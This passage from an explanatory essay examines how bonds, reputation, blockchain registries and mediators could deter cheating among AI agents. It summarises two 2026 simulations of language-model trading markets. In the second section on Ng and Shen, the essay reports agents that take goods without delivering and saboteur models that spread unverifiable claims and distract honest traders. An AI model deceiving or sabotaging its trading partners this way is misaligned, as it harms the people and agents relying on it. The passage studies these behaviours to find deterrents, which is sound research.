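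The two partners must lose the money, but others can still benefit from it. If each partner gave 7 to a charity and could confirm that the other had done so, the donations would deter parasites as well as destroying the money would. This would fail only if the parasite secretly controlled the charity.

### A bond compared with burnt money

Unlike a useless gift or a company's spending on its brand, a bond costs a well-behaved owner only what the money would have earned in the meantime. Suppose an agent locks up £100 for T periods without interest, and its other capital grows at a rate of r per period. To have £100 at the end, it would have needed to invest only £100 × (1 + r)^−T at the start, and it has in effect lost the rest. As a share of what it would have lost by burning the same sum, the bond costs

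1 − (1 + r)^−T.

| Growth per period | Locked up for 1 period | 3 periods | 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 10% | 9% | 25% | 61% |
| 50% | 33% | 70% | 98% |
| 100% | 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% |

An agent posts a £100 bond that earns nothing and is returned after three periods if the agent is honest. If the agent's capital grows 10% a period, locking up the money loses it about £25 in present value. If its capital doubles every period, it loses £87.50, because £12.50 would have grown to £100 in that time. An agent that cheats forfeits the bond and loses the full £100. Cheating therefore costs about £75 more than honesty at 10% growth, but only £12.50 more at 100% growth. For a very fast-growing agent, posting the bond is almost as expensive as burning the money, and deters cheating only slightly more.

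Bonds keep their advantage if they earn a return. With interest at rate i, the cost becomes 1 − ((1 + i)/(1 + r))^T. Ordinary interest hardly helps an agent that doubles every period, since a 5% rate reduces the cost over three periods only from 87.5% to 86%. The agent would do better to pledge something it can keep using, such as its servers, provided that the other side could seize them. The servers would keep earning at the usual rate, so the pledge would cost almost nothing.

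A fast-growing agent could also pay someone else to post the bond. A guarantor whose money would otherwise earn 5% gives up £14 by locking up £100 for three periods. It could therefore charge far less than £87.50, even after adding a charge for risk. The guarantor would then have a strong reason to inspect the agent, and would need some way to make the agent pay for misconduct.

A bond requires someone to decide whether its owner has cheated. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees partly because these need no such authority, which many people on the internet would distrust. The cost of a bond to honest agents depends on how accurate the judge is. Suppose a cheat can gain £10, growth is 10% a period, and bonds last three periods. If the judge catches every cheat, a bond of £10 is enough and costs an honest agent about £2.50 in lost growth. If the judge catches one in ten, the bond has to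 be about £31, because most cheats get their money back. It then costs an honest agent £7.70, not much less than burning £10 would. If the judge also wrongly took the bonds of one in ten honest agents, honest agents and cheats would expect to lose the same amount, and the bond would be useless as a signal.

### Whether reputation can discipline an AI agent

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation can't keep LLM agents honest because it depends on a body that persists, suffers and learns. A model's weights don't change while it works, and its operator can erase its memory. An agent with a bad record can disappear, and an identical copy can start again under a new name. Someone could also copy an agent with a good record and use the copy to cheat. They accept that people can punish an identifiable operator, but they expect this to become harder as agents hire other agents, and impossible for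 any that run without an owner.

This is a better argument against deterrence than against selection. If customers avoid a badly rated agent, it loses income and grows more slowly, whether or not it suffers or learns anything. Starting a new copy restores the program but not the lost capital. Selection can still fail when ratings don't stay with the program that earned them, which is the most serious problem raised by the examples of swapping and copying.

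Friedman and Resnick proved that when names are free, newcomers must pay dues, and that this makes the group worse off, often by only a few per cent. At one point, Hu and colleagues instead describe the result as a proof that cooperation collapses. They also concede that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but call this economic regulation rather than reputation.

Software developers are already building systems that combine the two. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for agents that use blockchains, shared ledgers whose past entries are very hard to alter. It defines three registries: one for agents' identities, one for clients' scores of agents from 0 to 100, and one for the results of independent checks. A checker might repeat the agent's work with its own money at stake, or rely on a cryptographic proof or secure hardware. Stronger checks are meant for riskier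 tasks, so a medical diagnosis would need more checking than a pizza order.

The standard makes the evidence public but leaves others to solve much of the problem of trust. According to Ethereum's specification, people can still use fake clients to inflate the scores of fake agents. The specification also doesn't set rules for rewarding checkers or taking their deposits. An agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, so a good agent's record could pass to a careless owner. But Steven Tadelis showed, in a model that Friedman and Resnick cite, that the chance to sell a good name can give an owner who plans to leave the market a reason to stay honest until then.

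A developer's post in a forum discussion of *ERC-8004* describes staking in a system called AgentChain. The client deposits the payment, and the agent that takes the job locks up collateral before it returns a result. Anyone watching can then dispute the result within a set time. The two sides repeatedly narrow down where their calculations differ until they reach a single step, which takes 11 rounds for a calculation of four billion steps. A proof of that step settles the dispute, and the loser forfeits its bond to the winner.

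This nearly removes the problem of a bad judge, because anyone can check a single step of arithmetic. But it shows only that the agent ran a particular program correctly, not that a contract summary was accurate or a business plan sensible. Bonds for that kind of work still depend on somebody's opinion.

### Eighteen traders and sixteen cheats

In two recent simulations, language models traded in markets where they could cheat one another. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a market of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each could make one of three goods but gained only from consuming the other two, so it had to trade. An agent could accept a trade, reject it, or take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. Each was instructed to maximise its own gains, with no obligation to cooperate.

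The researchers ran this market for 200 rounds under each of eight sets of rules. They added programs that always cheated: four after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight after round 150. The table shows how much the average honest agent gained.

| Rules added to free communication | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mediator carries out the trade | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
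| Agents can drop partners and see reputation scores | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation did best because neither side could cheat once both had handed a trade to the mediator, so they didn't need to know anything about each other. The service was also free, and the mediator could always see whether the goods were there. A real mediator would charge and might find it harder to judge what each side had delivered.

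Reputation scores and penalty contracts did worse than communication alone, but Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The scoring rule was also generous to newcomers, who started with a perfect score of 1 instead of having to earn it. Each act of cheating removed only a tenth of an agent's current score, so an agent that cheated in its first five trades still had a score of 0.59. This generosity can't fully explain the poor result, because the market with scores was already behind before any cheats arrived.

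The main problem with contracts was that few agents used them. Agents made 2,717 trades under the contract rules, compared with 12,563 with communication alone, and they broke 21% of the signed contracts that came due. Honest agents intended to deliver anyway, so they had little reason to go through the extra steps.

Paying to punish cheats left honest agents worst off. An agent could spend 1 to make another agent lose 3, but the punishment was anonymous, so it could not signal the punisher's character. In the experiments with human partners described earlier, people who paid to punish a cheat could at least win trust by being seen to do it.

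Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with language models that tried to damage the mediated market, and tested six versions of the models' instructions. The most effective version reduced honest agents' gains by 13%. These saboteurs mentioned real, verifiable trades, then added unverifiable claims about motives, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also wasted honest agents' time with tempting offers. Honest agents traded with each other 28.5% less in the 50 rounds after the first saboteurs arrived. The attack worked partly because the public record of trades could not show what an agent intended.

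### Trading to survive

Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *When Agent Markets Arrive*, built a market called Diagon in which poor agents disappeared and rich ones multiplied. Its 25 agents came from five model families, and each agent had one of five skill sets and started with $1. Every round, each agent received two tasks that it had to offer to the others, who submitted sealed bids with written proposals. The buyer chose one bid, and the winner did the work with real software tools. After seeing the result, the buyer chose to pay between 50% and 100% of the agreed price. Both agents' records showed the payment.

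Every six rounds, the poorest agent left the market and the richest produced a copy of itself. The copy had the same model and skills but no reputation, so it had to win customers' trust again.

After 24 rounds, agents in the market had 3.2 times as much wealth as agents in a comparison group who did all their own tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of specialising, because the payment rules also differed. The self-sufficient agents earned according to an objective score, while contractors in the market received at least half of the price even for bad work.

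About 42% of deals ended in a dispute, and the rate didn't fall over time. Agents with better reputations tended to end up richer, but the correlation was moderate (0.44) and could partly arise because good agents earn both money and praise. Buyers could recognise excellent work and obvious failures, but when quality was below the midpoint of the scale, their payments were only weakly related to it, so a bond that depended on their judgement would often have punished the wrong agent.

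Liu and colleagues then changed one feature at a time, running each change once. When agents could see which model family the others belonged to, the share of trades between families fell from 86% to 67%, and the market lost some of the benefits of specialisation. Inspection can thus do harm if it reveals an easily observed trait that buyers use in place of quality. Telling agents to be honest led to more disputes, because they criticised poor work more openly.

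The researchers also tried removing three agents every three rounds instead of one every six, and every outcome they tested got worse. In a longer run of 48 rounds at the normal rate, disputes increased in the second half as the surviving agents became more alike. Faster selection didn't produce better traders, at least over this period and in a market where agents couldn't pay for an audit, post a bond or buy anything to impress a customer.
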